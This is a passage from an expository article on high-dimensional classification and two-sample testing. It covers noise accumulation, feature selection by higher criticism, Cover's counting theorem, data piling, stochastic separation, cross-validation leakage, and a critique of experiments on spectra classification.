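The theory also requires γ to shrink slowly enough that γ⁴ times the sample size grows without limit, so halving γ takes more than 16 times as much data. Santoro and Panaretos illustrate the statistic's growth to infinity with two Brownian motions of different variance. They give a growth rate of γ^(−3/2), but this comes from an algebra error, and the correct rate is γ^(−1/2). Doubling the statistic would therefore mean dividing γ by four, which takes more than 256 times as much data. Their proof that the test eventually detects any fixed difference doesn't use the growth to infinity,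 and they say that a bound on its speed "remains elusive".

The test still often works well in practice. The table shows how often three tests detected a difference with 100 points from each source. The MMD test shown combines several kernel widths. The accuracy column, calculated separately, gives the best possible accuracy in identifying the source of a single point when both distributions are fully known.

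| Difference between the distributions | Features (d) | Best accuracy on one point | New test, with means | New test, centred at zero | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 1 in two features | 50 | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean shifted by 1 in two features | 1,500 | 76% | 34% | 26% | 35% |
| Variance 3 instead of 1 in five features | 50 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Variance 3 instead of 1 in five features | 1,500 | 80% | 83% | 94% | 17% |
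| Correlation 0.75 instead of 0.5 between all pairs | 500 | above 99.9999% | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Sphere of radius 1.02 instead of 1 | 250 | 100% | 28% | 91% | 74% |

The new test has a large advantage when the variances or correlations differ, but none when the difference is a shift in two of 1,500 features. For the spheres, Santoro and Panaretos report that the version with means detected the difference 28% of the time, while MMD detected it 74% of the time. This contradicts their statement that both versions do at least as well as the best competitor in all eight of their simulated settings.

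Either testing or classifying can be the easier problem. In the one-feature example, a test on a large sample detects the difference almost every time, but single points are nearly impossible to classify. With the spheres, someone who knows the two radii can classify any point by measuring its length, but a general test that doesn't use the radii can easily miss the difference with 100 points per source. Increasing the number of features from 50 to 1,500 by adding irrelevant ones leaves the best accuracy for the shifted means at 76%, but the tests' detection rates fall to about a third or less.

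Santoro and Panaretos also tested real images. One comparison was between handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and imitations generated by a neural network. The other was between the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later set meant to match them. The detection rates were:

| Comparison | Images from each source | New test, with means | MMD | MMD adjusted for variance |
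|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated digits | 300 | 99% | 43% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,000 | 82% | 29% | 78% |

The last column shows results for an existing test that compares mean embeddings but divides the difference along each axis by the variance along that axis, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. It performs almost as well as the new test, so most of the improvement over plain MMD on these images seems to come from accounting for variance, and little from the covariance embeddings that make the constructed Gaussians singular.

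A detection rate of 99% means that the test almost always detects a difference between two batches of 300 digits, not that anyone could correctly label 99% of individual digits as real or generated. With enough data, a test can detect a total variation distance of 0.01, even though the best possible accuracy on one image at that distance is 50.5%.

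## How many labelled examples does it take to learn the separating rule?

Counting white pixels classifies 98% of the black-and-white images correctly, but someone who doesn't know that rule has to learn each pixel's weight from labelled examples. With 20 images per class, they would classify only about 60% of new images correctly. Reaching 90% would take about 870 images per class.

### A rule built from two averages

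A simple way to learn the weights is to average the N training cases of each class and subtract one average from the other. The rule multiplies each feature of a new case by its weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a cutoff halfway between the classes.

Suppose the features are independent with variance 1. As before, μ is the list of true differences between the class means, and ‖μ‖² is the sum of their squares. The true weights would give the Bayes accuracy, Φ(‖μ‖/2). The estimated weights do worse, for the following reasons:

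1. An average of N cases has variance 1/N on each feature, so each estimated difference has variance 2/N around the true one.
2. The gap between the two classes' average totals is the sum of every estimated difference times the true one. The sampling errors are as often positive as negative, so they mostly cancel and leave a gap of about ‖μ‖².
3. The variance of the total within a class is the sum of the squared weights. Squared errors can't cancel, and each feature adds about 2/N, so the variance is about ‖μ‖² + 2d/N.
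4. The cutoff is half the gap away from each class average. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation gives

Accuracy ≈ Φ( ‖μ‖² / (2√(‖μ‖² + 2d/N)) )

Without the term 2d/N, the formula would give the Bayes accuracy. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, call the effect of this term "noise accumulation". Each weight may be nearly right, but the errors add up over all the features. Fan and Fan prove a version of the formula for Gaussian features, provided that N‖μ‖²/√d grows without limit.

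The formula leaves out both the errors in the cutoff and the part of step 2 that doesn't quite cancel. Turgeman and Tirer include them, which adds ‖μ‖²/N + d/N² under the square root. These terms matter only when there are very few training cases.

### When extra features help and when they hurt

Suppose first that every feature differs by δ = 0.1. With 10,000 features, ‖μ‖² is 100, and the learned rule has these accuracies:

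| Examples per class (N) | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | above 99.999% |
| No limit | above 99.9999% |

(The first row includes the smaller terms. Without them it would be 64%.)

With ten examples per class, the weights are mostly noise. Each has a sampling error of about 0.45, more than four times the true difference, and only 59% have the right sign. But the 10,000 weights are still useful together because each is slightly more likely to have the right sign than the wrong one. With a little under 50,000 features of the same kind, ten examples per class would be enough for 99% accuracy. A rule with the true weights needs about 2,200 features to reach the same accuracy.

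Now suppose that the total signal is fixed at ‖μ‖² = 10, and that any further features have the same distribution in both classes. With 100 examples per class:

| Features (d) | Learned rule | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 54% | 94% |

The learned rule gives every extra feature a small random weight, and with 100,000 features these weights together add enough noise to hide the signal. The rule still classifies all 200 training cases correctly, but it would do so even if their labels were random. To get 90% of new cases right, it needs about 380 examples per class with 1,000 features and about 38,000 per class with 100,000 features.

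When sampling noise dominates, the learned rule needs ‖μ‖² to be well above √(d/N), while the best rule only needs it well above 1. If all the features differ equally, δ therefore has to be several times 1/(dN)^¼, a stricter requirement than the earlier 1/√d. With 10,000 features and ten examples per class, the two thresholds are 0.056 and 0.01. At a difference of 0.05, which lies between them, the true weights give 99.4% accuracy but learned weights give only 61%.

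Fan and Fan prove a similar result for correlated features, provided the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix stays bounded. They consider the *independence rule*, also called naive Bayes, which weights each feature by its own difference and variance and ignores correlation. If the squared distance between the classes is too small compared with √(d/N), the rule's worst-case error tends to 50%, even if the classes become perfectly separable.

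### Could another method learn faster?

No method can avoid this problem without some advance knowledge of μ. In *An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning*, Rohban, Ishwar and colleagues (2013) study Gaussian classes with a fixed Bayes error, however small. They show that if the number of features grows faster than the number of training cases, the worst-case error of any learning method is, in the limit, no better than that of a coin toss.

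Their proof chooses the direction of the mean difference uniformly at random. The best method is then essentially the rule above, which projects new cases onto the difference of the averages. Its error tends to 50%, so in the limit no method can do better on average over all directions, and a method's worst-case error is at least as high as its average.

The result still holds when we know something about the direction, as long as the directions that remain possible make up a fixed share of all directions. For example, knowing which class is higher on each of ten features rules out all but one in 1,024 directions, but the limiting worst-case error is still 50%.

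Prior knowledge avoids this result only if it rules out almost every direction. Knowing that class B is whiter by the same amount everywhere does this, because it leaves only one direction. Rohban and colleagues give the example of a stroke, which may affect only a small region of a brain scan and be easy to detect if you know where to look. A common assumption of this kind is *sparsity*, which means that a few features account for most of the difference.

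### Estimating the correlations

If the features are correlated, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ, so the learner also has to estimate the covariance matrix Σ. *Fisher's rule* inserts the estimated differences and covariances into this formula. With 10,000 features, Σ has about 50 million distinct entries.

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compare Fisher's rule with the independence rule. They assume Gaussian classes at least a distance c apart, whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues between two fixed positive bounds. They show that:

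- If d/N grows without limit, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule tends to 50%.
- If (log d)/N tends to zero, the worst-case error of the independence rule tends to 1 − Φ(c√K/(1 + K)), where K is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.

Fisher's rule fails because there are too few training cases to estimate Σ. With 100 cases per class, the estimated matrix shows variation in only 198 directions, so it has no inverse. The usual substitute for the inverse ignores the other directions. With 10,000 independent features, this discards about 98% of the squared difference between the classes. In the first example above, with δ = 0.1 and N = 100, Fisher's rule would classify about 66% of cases correctly, while the rule that ignores correlation gets 99.8% right. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis*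 (2009) shows that Fisher's rule can fail to reach the Bayes error even when the number of training cases grows in proportion to the number of features, if it stays below some fixed fraction of that number.

The independence rule can also lose accuracy when features are correlated. If K = 1, the features are uncorrelated and the rule reaches the Bayes error. Bickel and Levina roughly estimate K at 30 for a set of leukaemia data. With that K and a Bayes error of 5%, the rule's worst-case error is 28%, but on those data it did much better than Fisher's rule. If every pair of features has the same positive correlation, K grows with d and the guarantee disappears.

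Bickel and Levina's independence rule succeeds with so many features, while Fan and Fan's can fail, because only Bickel and Levina assume that the class means lie in a known compact set. This assumption forces the later features to carry very little of the signal. The learner can then shrink the later estimates towards zero by amounts fixed in advance, which stops the noise from accumulating.

Ignoring correlation can substantially reduce accuracy even when both distributions are known. In the earlier two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9, where only the first feature differs, the independence rule is 69% accurate and the best rule is 87% accurate. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives a case in which the independence rule has an error of 30.9% and Fisher's rule, with the true covariances, has an error of only 6.7%. The two rules are equally accurate only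 if μ is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix.

*Regularisation* is a compromise in which the learner estimates Σ but assumes it has a simple structure. For features in a natural order, such as points along a signal, Bickel and Levina propose keeping only the correlations between features that are close together. They also assume that the correlation depends only on the distance between two features, so all pairs the same distance apart can contribute to one estimate. With 10,000 features, even a single case provides 9,999 pairs of neighbours from which to estimate their shared correlation. If the correlations fade quickly enough with distance, and the class means satisfy the earlier assumption, the worst-case error approaches the best possible one.

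### Keeping only the best features

When only a few features matter, the learner can try to find them and drop the rest. Keeping m features replaces 2d/N in the accuracy formula with 2m/N, but loses any signal the dropped features carried. When noise dominates, adding a feature improves accuracy only if its squared difference is more than half the average for the features already included. Leaving out a feature can therefore improve accuracy even if that feature differs between the classes.

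Fan and Fan's method, called FAIR, ranks the features by a t-statistic, which is the estimated difference divided by its estimated standard error. It then applies the independence rule to the top m, and chooses m by minimising an estimated bound on the error. They tested it in a simulation with 4,500 mildly correlated features, of which about 90 differed between the classes, many of them only slightly. There were 30 training cases per class, and the errors on new cases, averaged over 100 runs, were:

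| Features used | Error |
|---|---|
| All 4,500 | 25.2% |
| Top features by t-statistic, number chosen by FAIR (about 30) | 1.5% |
| Top features by t-statistic, best number in hindsight | 1.3% |
| Top features by true difference, best number in hindsight | 0.2% |

Selection recovers most of the loss here. The last two rows show what it costs not to know the true ranking.

The results on real data were more mixed. The prostate cancer data contain about 12,600 genes, with 102 training samples and 34 test samples from a different experiment. FAIR kept two genes and misclassified nine of the 34 test samples. The test set had 25 tumour samples and nine normal ones, so labelling every sample "tumour" would also have produced nine errors.

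### Rare and weak features

Selection works well when the useful features stand out from the noise, but they may not. Suppose each of a million features gets a z-score, its estimated difference divided by the sampling error √(2/N). A feature with a true difference of δ has an expected z-score of τ = δ√(N/2). If τ is 2, thousands of useless features will score higher by chance.

Donoho and Jin (2008), in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*, worked out when selection can still succeed. In their model, the features are independent, d^(1−β) of the d features are useful, and the useful ones all have the same expected z-score, τ = √(2r ln d). A larger β makes the useful features rarer, and a smaller r makes them weaker. The number of features goes to infinity, while the training size grows only like a power of log d. The learner keeps the features whose z-scores exceed some threshold.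 Success then depends on whether r is above or below a boundary:

- ρ(β) = 0 for β up to 1/2
- ρ(β) = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1

With the best threshold, the error tends to zero if r is above ρ(β) and to 50% if r is below it. A plot of this boundary, with rarity on one axis and strength on the other, is called a *phase diagram*. Jiashun Jin showed in 2009 that no classifier can solve the problem below the boundary, and Moryoussef and Kipnis extend this result to many classes. They find that the boundary stays the same for any fixed number of classes, but the useful features have to be stronger if the number of classes grows in proportion to log d.

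For a million features, the boundary gives these values:

| Useful features | Expected z-score at the boundary (τ) | Useless features with a z-score at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 1.7 | about 96,000 |
| 100 | 2.1 | about 32,000 |
| 32 | 2.6 | about 8,600 |
| 10 | 3.1 | about 1,900 |

With many more than √d useful features (here 1,000), selection isn't needed in the limit, because even very weak features add up.

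With a finite number of features, the change at the boundary is gradual. Suppose 100 of a million features are useful, each with an expected z-score of 3, and there are ten training cases per class. Each useful feature then differs between the classes by 1.34 standard deviations, so a rule using only those 100 features would almost never make a mistake. A rule learned from all million features is only 58% accurate. Keeping only the features whose z-scores pass the best threshold, about 4.3, raises accuracy to a little under 90%.

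This threshold is well above the useful features' expected score. Only about ten of the 100 useful features pass it, along with about 17 useless ones. Lowering the threshold to 3 would let in about 50 useful features but also 2,700 useless ones. Donoho and Jin found that in part of the success region, nearly all the selected features are useless, but the classifier's error still tends to zero. Researchers often set the threshold so that only a small share of the selected features are false discoveries, but that approach succeeds in a much smaller part of the phase diagram.

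The best threshold depends on how rare and how strong the useful features are, which the learner doesn't know. Donoho and Jin set it by *higher criticism*, an idea from the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's illustration, a young scientist runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels:

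1. Convert each feature's z-score into a p-value, the probability that a useless feature would score at least as high in absolute value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one π_i. If every feature were useless, π_i would be close to i/d.
3. For each i in the smallest tenth, calculate √d (i/d − π_i) / √((i/d)(1 − i/d)), which measures how far the share of small p-values exceeds what chance would produce.
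4. Find the i with the largest value, and keep the first i features.

In its idealised form, which replaces the observed z-scores by their expected distribution, this method succeeds everywhere that the best threshold does.

Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, applied the method to lung cancer data with 12,533 genes and 32 training samples. It kept 182 genes and classified all 149 test samples correctly. FAIR kept 31 genes on the same split and made seven errors. These results fit the idea that keeping more genes, including some uninformative ones, can work better than keeping only informative ones. However, two results on one data set are weak evidence, and the two teams also prepared the data differently.

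Selection and regularisation can also work together. Donoho and Jin describe an extension of higher criticism that handles correlated features using an estimate of Σ⁻¹. It is asymptotically optimal if that estimate is reasonably good and most entries of Σ⁻¹ are zero, so each feature is directly related to only a few others.

### Reducing the dimension first

By the data processing inequality, processing the features can't lower the Bayes error, but it can help a trained classifier. Turgeman and Tirer proved this in December 2025 for the rule built from two averages. If the features are independent with equal variance and both classes have the same number of training cases, then for every k smaller than d, some reduction from d to k dimensions lowers the rule's approximate error, however large the training set is.

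Their reduction projects the data onto k directions that include the direction of μ, so in the accuracy formula ‖μ‖² stays the same while 2d/N falls to 2k/N. In the example with ‖μ‖² = 10 and N = 100, going from 100,000 dimensions to 1,000 would raise accuracy from 54% to 82%. The gain shrinks as the training set grows. With 2,000 features, ‖μ‖ = 1.5 and 5,000 examples per class, halving the dimension lowers the error only from about 26.0% to 24.5%.

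The projection has to preserve μ, which is what the learner was trying to find. Turgeman and Tirer show that unlabelled data can supply it. Pooled cases from both classes vary most along the line between the class means, so enough unlabelled cases will reveal that line. This is useful when unlabelled data are easier to get than labels, but it doesn't get around the impossibility result, because the extra information comes from extra data.

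The theorem applies only to this classifier, and it describes an approximation to the classifier's error that is accurate when both d and k are large. Turgeman and Tirer also trained neural networks on noisy photographs, with and without a preliminary step that removed noise or compressed each image into a shorter list of numbers. This step reduced the error, and the relative reduction was largest for training sets of intermediate size, as in the theory.

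### When computing time is the obstacle

Even with plenty of data, a separating rule may be too hard to compute. Suppose a cipher turns a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look like coin tosses, with a new key each time. It can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so checking a string against a complete list of the cipher's outputs would distinguish them from real coin tosses almost without error. But the list is far too long to use, and if the cipher is secure, no practical program can do noticeably better than guessing, even with many labelled examples. A less artificial case is *clustering*, in which the learner sorts cases into two groups without any labels. Jin, Ke and Wang (2015), in *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems*, derive a phase diagram for this problem too, which shows where the useful features are too rare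 and weak for any method to succeed. Even where some method can succeed, there may not be a fast one. Trying every set of 100 features out of a million, for instance, would mean checking about 10^442 sets. Arguments that fast methods must sometimes fail where exhaustive search succeeds typically assume that no fast algorithm exists for another problem, such as finding a small hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

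## Why can a classifier split two samples when there is no difference at all?

In the previous section, a rule learned from 100,000 features got all 200 training cases right, but only 54% of new cases. The perfect fit meant little, because when there are more features than cases, every possible labeling of the cases has a linear rule that fits it.

### More features than cases

A linear rule for d features has d + 1 adjustable numbers, which are d weights and a cutoff. Suppose we have d + 1 points and want the weighted sum minus the cutoff to be exactly +1 at every point labelled A and −1 at every point labelled B. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If no flat surface (a line for two features, a plane for three) contains all the points, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. The boundary where the weighted sum equals the cutoff then splits the sample perfectly.

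With two features, for example, a straight line can split any three points that don't lie on one line, under all eight possible labellings. It can't always split four points. If they form a square, and each diagonal pair of corners shares a label that differs from the other pair's, no straight line works.

Measurements that vary continuously in every direction meet the condition with probability one. If we measure 100 such features on 101 people, a linear rule can perfectly separate the sick from the healthy, or people with odd phone numbers from people with even ones.

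The same argument shows why the split may be useless for prediction. Adding a new point to a sample of at most d points gives at most d + 1 points, so one rule fits the sample and labels the new point A, while another fits the sample equally well and labels the new point B.

### About two points per feature

A larger sample can still be easy to split. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of labellings that a flat boundary can split. For n points in total, of which no flat surface contains more than d, it is

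2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm* (2023) gives the count in this form. The result itself is older than Cover's paper. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier authors and traces a version of the proof to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

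Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof for boundaries through the origin, and the same steps work here:

1. Add one point to a sample of n. Every labelling that a boundary could split before now leads to either one or two labellings that a boundary can split.
2. It leads to two if some boundary that splits the old points passes exactly through the new one, because a slight shift then puts the new point on either side.
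3. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number. The number of labellings for which this is possible is therefore the count for n points and d − 1 features.
4. The count for n + 1 points and d features is thus the count for n points and d features plus the count for n points and d − 1 features. Binomial coefficients follow the same addition rule, and a single point has two labellings, which gives the formula.

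There are 2ⁿ labellings altogether. Dividing by this number shows that the share that a flat boundary can split equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The share is exactly one half when n = 2(d + 1), and because the number of heads concentrates around its average, the change around that point becomes sharper as d grows:

| Points per feature (n/d) | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
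|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| 1.8 | 83% | 95% | above 99.99% |
| 2 | 68% | 56% | 52% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 2.5 | 27% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |

Suppose a researcher measures 100 features on 180 people and assigns each person to a group by coin toss. There is a 95% chance that some flat boundary separates the two groups perfectly, though no rule can predict the next toss. Cover puts the capacity of such a boundary at two random patterns per adjustable weight, a figure that agreed with earlier experiments.

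Curved boundaries have more weights than flat ones, so they have a higher capacity. A quadratic boundary in 100 features has 5,151 coefficients, counting the constant, so it can split half of all labellings of 10,302 points. The extra features added by the kernels in the previous sections also make a sample easier to split, even when they leave the Bayes error unchanged.

Cover also asked how often the training data determine a new point's label. If a boundary can split a randomly labelled sample with ten points per feature, different boundaries that fit the sample can still give different labels to about one new point in nine. With fewer than two points per feature, this is true of nearly all new points when d is large.

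The number of features can overstate the capacity. If images of 10,000 pixels are all weighted sums of the same 50 images, boundaries through the origin have a capacity of about 100 points, not 20,000. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) proves more generally that the capacity depends on how many directions the data span. That number can exceed the data's intrinsic dimension. A curve is one-dimensional, but if it bends through all 10,000 directions, points on it can be as easy to split as points scattered through the whole space.

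For years, many people took Cover's result as a reason to keep the number of features below half the number of training cases. One teacher, writing on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, taught this rule for 25 years, then stopped because neural networks and other classifiers kept predicting well with far more features. He objects that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally likely, whereas real labels are usually related to the measurements. This is a good objection to the rule of thumb. In the previous section, 10,000 small differences and 100 examples per class were enough for 99.8% accuracy on new cases. But if a classifier could probably have split the same samples perfectly with random labels, a perfect split is still no evidence of a real difference.

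### The shape of a small sample

Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, keep the number of cases fixed and let the number of features grow. As in the earlier thin-shell examples, all the cases end up almost equally far from the centre, and all pairs of cases almost equally far apart. Lines from the centre to any two cases meet at nearly a right angle, typically within a degree for 10,000 independent standard Gaussian features.

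Three cases therefore form an almost equilateral triangle, and four form an almost regular tetrahedron. The general shape, with every corner equally far from every other, is a *regular simplex*. Hall and colleagues plotted ten random samples of three points each. With two features, the triangles had all sorts of shapes. With 20, they were roughly equilateral, and with 20,000, they were almost exactly equilateral and differed mainly in the direction they faced. The result also holds for other distributions if the features have similar variances overall and depend on one another only weakly.

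If both classes have the same distribution, all the cases together form one simplex. A flat boundary can separate any group of its corners from the rest, and since the corners are all alike, you can't tell from the shape which grouping matches the real labels.

Unequal sample sizes can make a useless classifier look good. Suppose there is no difference between the classes, and we have 80 training cases from class A and 20 from class B, again with 10,000 features. The average of 80 cases lies closer to the centre than the average of 20, because more of the noise cancels. A new case is about 100.6 from the first average and 102.5 from the second, and these distances vary so little that the rule built from two averages labels practically every new case "A". If the new cases are also 80% class A, the rule is 80% accurate even though the features carry no information about class.

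Hall and colleagues prove a similar result for the *support vector machine*, which puts the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the two training samples. Let σ_A² and σ_B² be the average variances of the features in the two classes, and N_A and N_B the numbers of training cases. In the limit, the classifier assigns all new cases to the same class if the average squared mean difference per feature is below |σ_A²/N_A − σ_B²/N_B|, and classifies them all correctly if it is above this threshold. In a simulation with 1,000 features, equal variances, and training samples of two and five cases, when the mean differences were small, the classifier got nearly all new cases wrong for the class with two training cases and nearly all right for the class with five.

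### Data piling

The equations at the start of this section give every training case in class A a value of exactly +1 and every case in class B exactly −1, so projecting the cases onto the direction given by the weights puts each class on a single point. Statisticians call this *data piling*. Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021) note in *Double data piling leads to perfect classification* that it occurs in any data set with more than n − 2 features, and that it can be a sign of overfitting.

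When there are many features, infinitely many directions have this property. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, study the one that puts the two piles farthest apart. Its weights come from Fisher's rule, but use the covariance of all the cases together instead of the covariance within each class. Ahn (2006), in *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, shows that this does not change the direction when there are enough cases for Fisher's rule to work normally.

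Ahn's example has 4,000 independent features with variance 1 and 30 cases per class. The class means differ by 0.2 on every feature, and in the plot each class forms a single sharp pile. The table compares this example with one in which the classes have identical distributions. The figures are approximate, and distances are in standard deviations of a single feature:

| | Means differ by 0.2 | No difference |
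|---|---|---|
| Distance between the training piles | 20 | 16 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance between the averages of new cases | 8 | 0 |
| Accuracy on new cases | above 99.99% | 50% |
| Best possible accuracy | above 99.99% | 50% |

A plot of the training cases looks almost the same whether or not the distributions differ, with two perfect piles far apart. New cases instead spread out with a standard deviation of about 1. When there is no difference, both classes spread around the same point, midway between the piles.

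Chang and colleagues found a second direction, also calculated from training data alone, along which new cases do pile up as the number of features grows. Regularisation often adds a constant to the estimated variances, but their method subtracts a constant. The method works only when the class means really differ across almost all the features, so it can't produce accurate predictions from noise.

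### Cutting one point off from trillions

Two points per feature is the limit for typical random labellings. If we only want to separate one point from all the others, the sample can be far larger. The first section mentioned 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball, each of which a linear rule can separate from the rest. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, prove this. For a single chosen point x in a ball of radius 1, the argument goes as follows:

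1. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. The probability that x is within r of the centre is r^d, which for r = 1/√2 and d = 100 is 2⁻⁵⁰.
2. Draw the plane perpendicular to the line from the centre to x, at distance r from the centre. Another random point lies beyond this plane with probability at most ½(1 − r²)^(d/2), or 2⁻⁵¹.
3. Add up these probabilities for all the other points. The total stays below 1% for samples of up to about 22 trillion points.

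The limit for separating every point in the sample is lower because there are so many pairs to check, but both limits grow exponentially with dimension. Donoho and Tanner had already proved a similar result for Gaussian samples and called it surprising. Gorban and colleagues added that Fisher's simple rule is enough, so there is no need to search for a boundary.

The points don't have to be uniformly distributed. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, give two informal conditions: the distribution has no heavy tails, and no region of tiny volume has a large probability. In one version, all the points lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and their density is at most (4/3)^d times the uniform density. In 100 dimensions, a random point can then be separated from any fixed set of fewer than 828,180 points with probability 99%.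 The limit is 91 points in 50 dimensions and about 68 trillion in 200. If the data lie along a straight line, the conditions fail however many features there are, and only the two end points can be separated from the rest.

Gorban and colleagues developed these theorems to correct mistakes in AI systems. If a system makes an error, a linear rule can separate that case from the known correct ones and trigger a different answer, leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

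But separating a known point doesn't help to identify new cases of the same kind. In the ball example, the region beyond the plane has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, so another random point will almost never fall there. The rule works only for the point it was built for, and perhaps near copies of it. Predicting new errors requires a region where errors are more common than correct answers, which exists only if the two distributions differ.

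### When chance looks like success

Testing on new cases normally shows when a rule has only fitted noise, but not if information about those cases has leaked into training.

Choosing features before cross-validation commonly leaks information from the test labels into training. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 features unrelated to the class. They use all 50 cases to pick the 100 features most correlated with the labels, and only then cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier on those features. Over 50 simulations, the average estimated error was 3%, although the true error of any classifier was 50%.

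With 25 cases per class, the difference between the class averages on a pure-noise feature has a standard error of about 0.28. The 100 largest of 5,000 such differences average about 0.75 in size, so together they put the two groups about 7.5 standard deviations apart. The estimate is so far off because every case helped to create these differences, including the ones later held back for testing. Avoiding the error requires choosing the features again in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training cases. The accuracy then falls to about 50%.

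Picking the best of many classifiers by their test accuracy causes a milder form of the same problem. With 20 test cases from two equally likely classes, a classifier that guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If 20 such classifiers guess independently, the chance that at least one does so is about a third.

Another leak occurs when the same person contributes several measurements, and some go into training and others into testing. Suppose each person has ten scans with 10,000 features of variance 1, and half of that variance comes from stable differences between people. Two scans of the same person are then about 100 apart, while scans of different people are about 141 apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier will almost always find another scan of the same person and copy its label. It will be nearly 100% accurate even if each person's label was decided by a coin toss, but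 it will be right only half the time for people outside the training set.

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues trained neural networks on individual slices of brain scans and, as a check, ran one experiment with random labels. Accuracy in that experiment was about 96% when slices from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 50% when all of a person's slices had to be in the same set.

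Random labels are a useful check for other studies too. The researcher shuffles the labels, giving all measurements of one person the same label, and repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of features. If the average accuracy over many shuffles is clearly above chance, information about the test labels has leaked into training. The check can't detect a real but irrelevant difference, such as one caused by using a different instrument for each class, because shuffling also breaks the link between that difference and the labels.

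## What did the experiments on noise and olive-oil spectra show?

Spectra can contain many real but irrelevant differences between classes. A *spectrum* records the intensity of light at many wavelengths, often about a thousand, and chemists train classifiers on spectra to identify substances or grade food. Michelucci and Venturini noticed that these classifiers do well on almost any set of spectra, often without proof that the classifiers use chemical information. In an April 2026 paper in the journal *Analyst*, they attribute this success to the data's high dimension. They argue that with a thousand features, tiny differences in detector noise, background light or data processing add up until the classes become separable.

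This explanation claims that measurement artefacts can predict the label, and that they do so because there are so many features. The experiments give some support to the first claim and much less to the second.

### Telling noise from noise

In the first experiments, Michelucci and Venturini generated two classes of Gaussian noise with the same mean and between 1 and 5,000 features. The standard deviation was 1 in one class and up to 3 in the other. One experiment classified each sample by applying the ideal cutoff to its squared length. The others used quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), a classifier that estimates the mean and covariance of each class from training data. Accuracy on new noise started near 50% and rose with both the difference in standard deviation and the number of features.

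This is the thin-shell effect again, and the results fit the earlier arithmetic. Reaching 99% accuracy takes roughly 160 independent features when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, but only about two dozen when they are 1 and 2.

In one version, neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.95, and features further apart were less correlated. Accuracy then rose more slowly with dimension, and Michelucci and Venturini concluded that correlation slows down the effect of high dimension. But one class was still a rescaled copy of the other, so by the whitening argument the classes overlapped as much as they did without correlation, and only the classifier did worse.

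The likely cause is QDA's regularisation setting of 0.4. If the experiments used the scikit-learn library, as the setting's name suggests, QDA replaced every estimated variance v with 0.6v + 0.4. With these correlations, half of the axes along which the data vary independently have a variance below about 0.05. If the classes differ by 10% in standard deviation, their variances differ by 21%. Regularisation shrinks that difference to 1.5% or less on those axes, so QDA loses most of the evidence there.

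Another experiment used skewed noise with 50 features and 100 cases per class. Michelucci and Venturini report that "tiny" changes in mean, spread or skewness made the classes almost perfectly distinguishable. Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, separated the classes with the smallest changes, and nearest-neighbour rules required the largest. But they plotted the shift in the mean as a fraction of the mean, which was 10, while the standard deviation was about 1, so a 10% shift moves every feature by about one standard deviation. With a shift that large, a classifier can reach about 69% accuracy from one feature and more than 99.9% from 50 independent features.

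Logistic regression also reached 100% when only spread and skewness changed, even though it uses a weighted sum of the features and so depends mainly on differences between the means. This is probably because Michelucci and Venturini fixed the distribution's location parameter, which isn't its mean. Raising the skew parameter from 0.5 to 4.5, the largest value they tried, moves the mean by about 0.4, or roughly half a standard deviation, on every feature.

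### Three tests on artificial spectra

The next experiments used simulated spectra, each with a single peak of height 1. The peak's centre varied randomly between spectra, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

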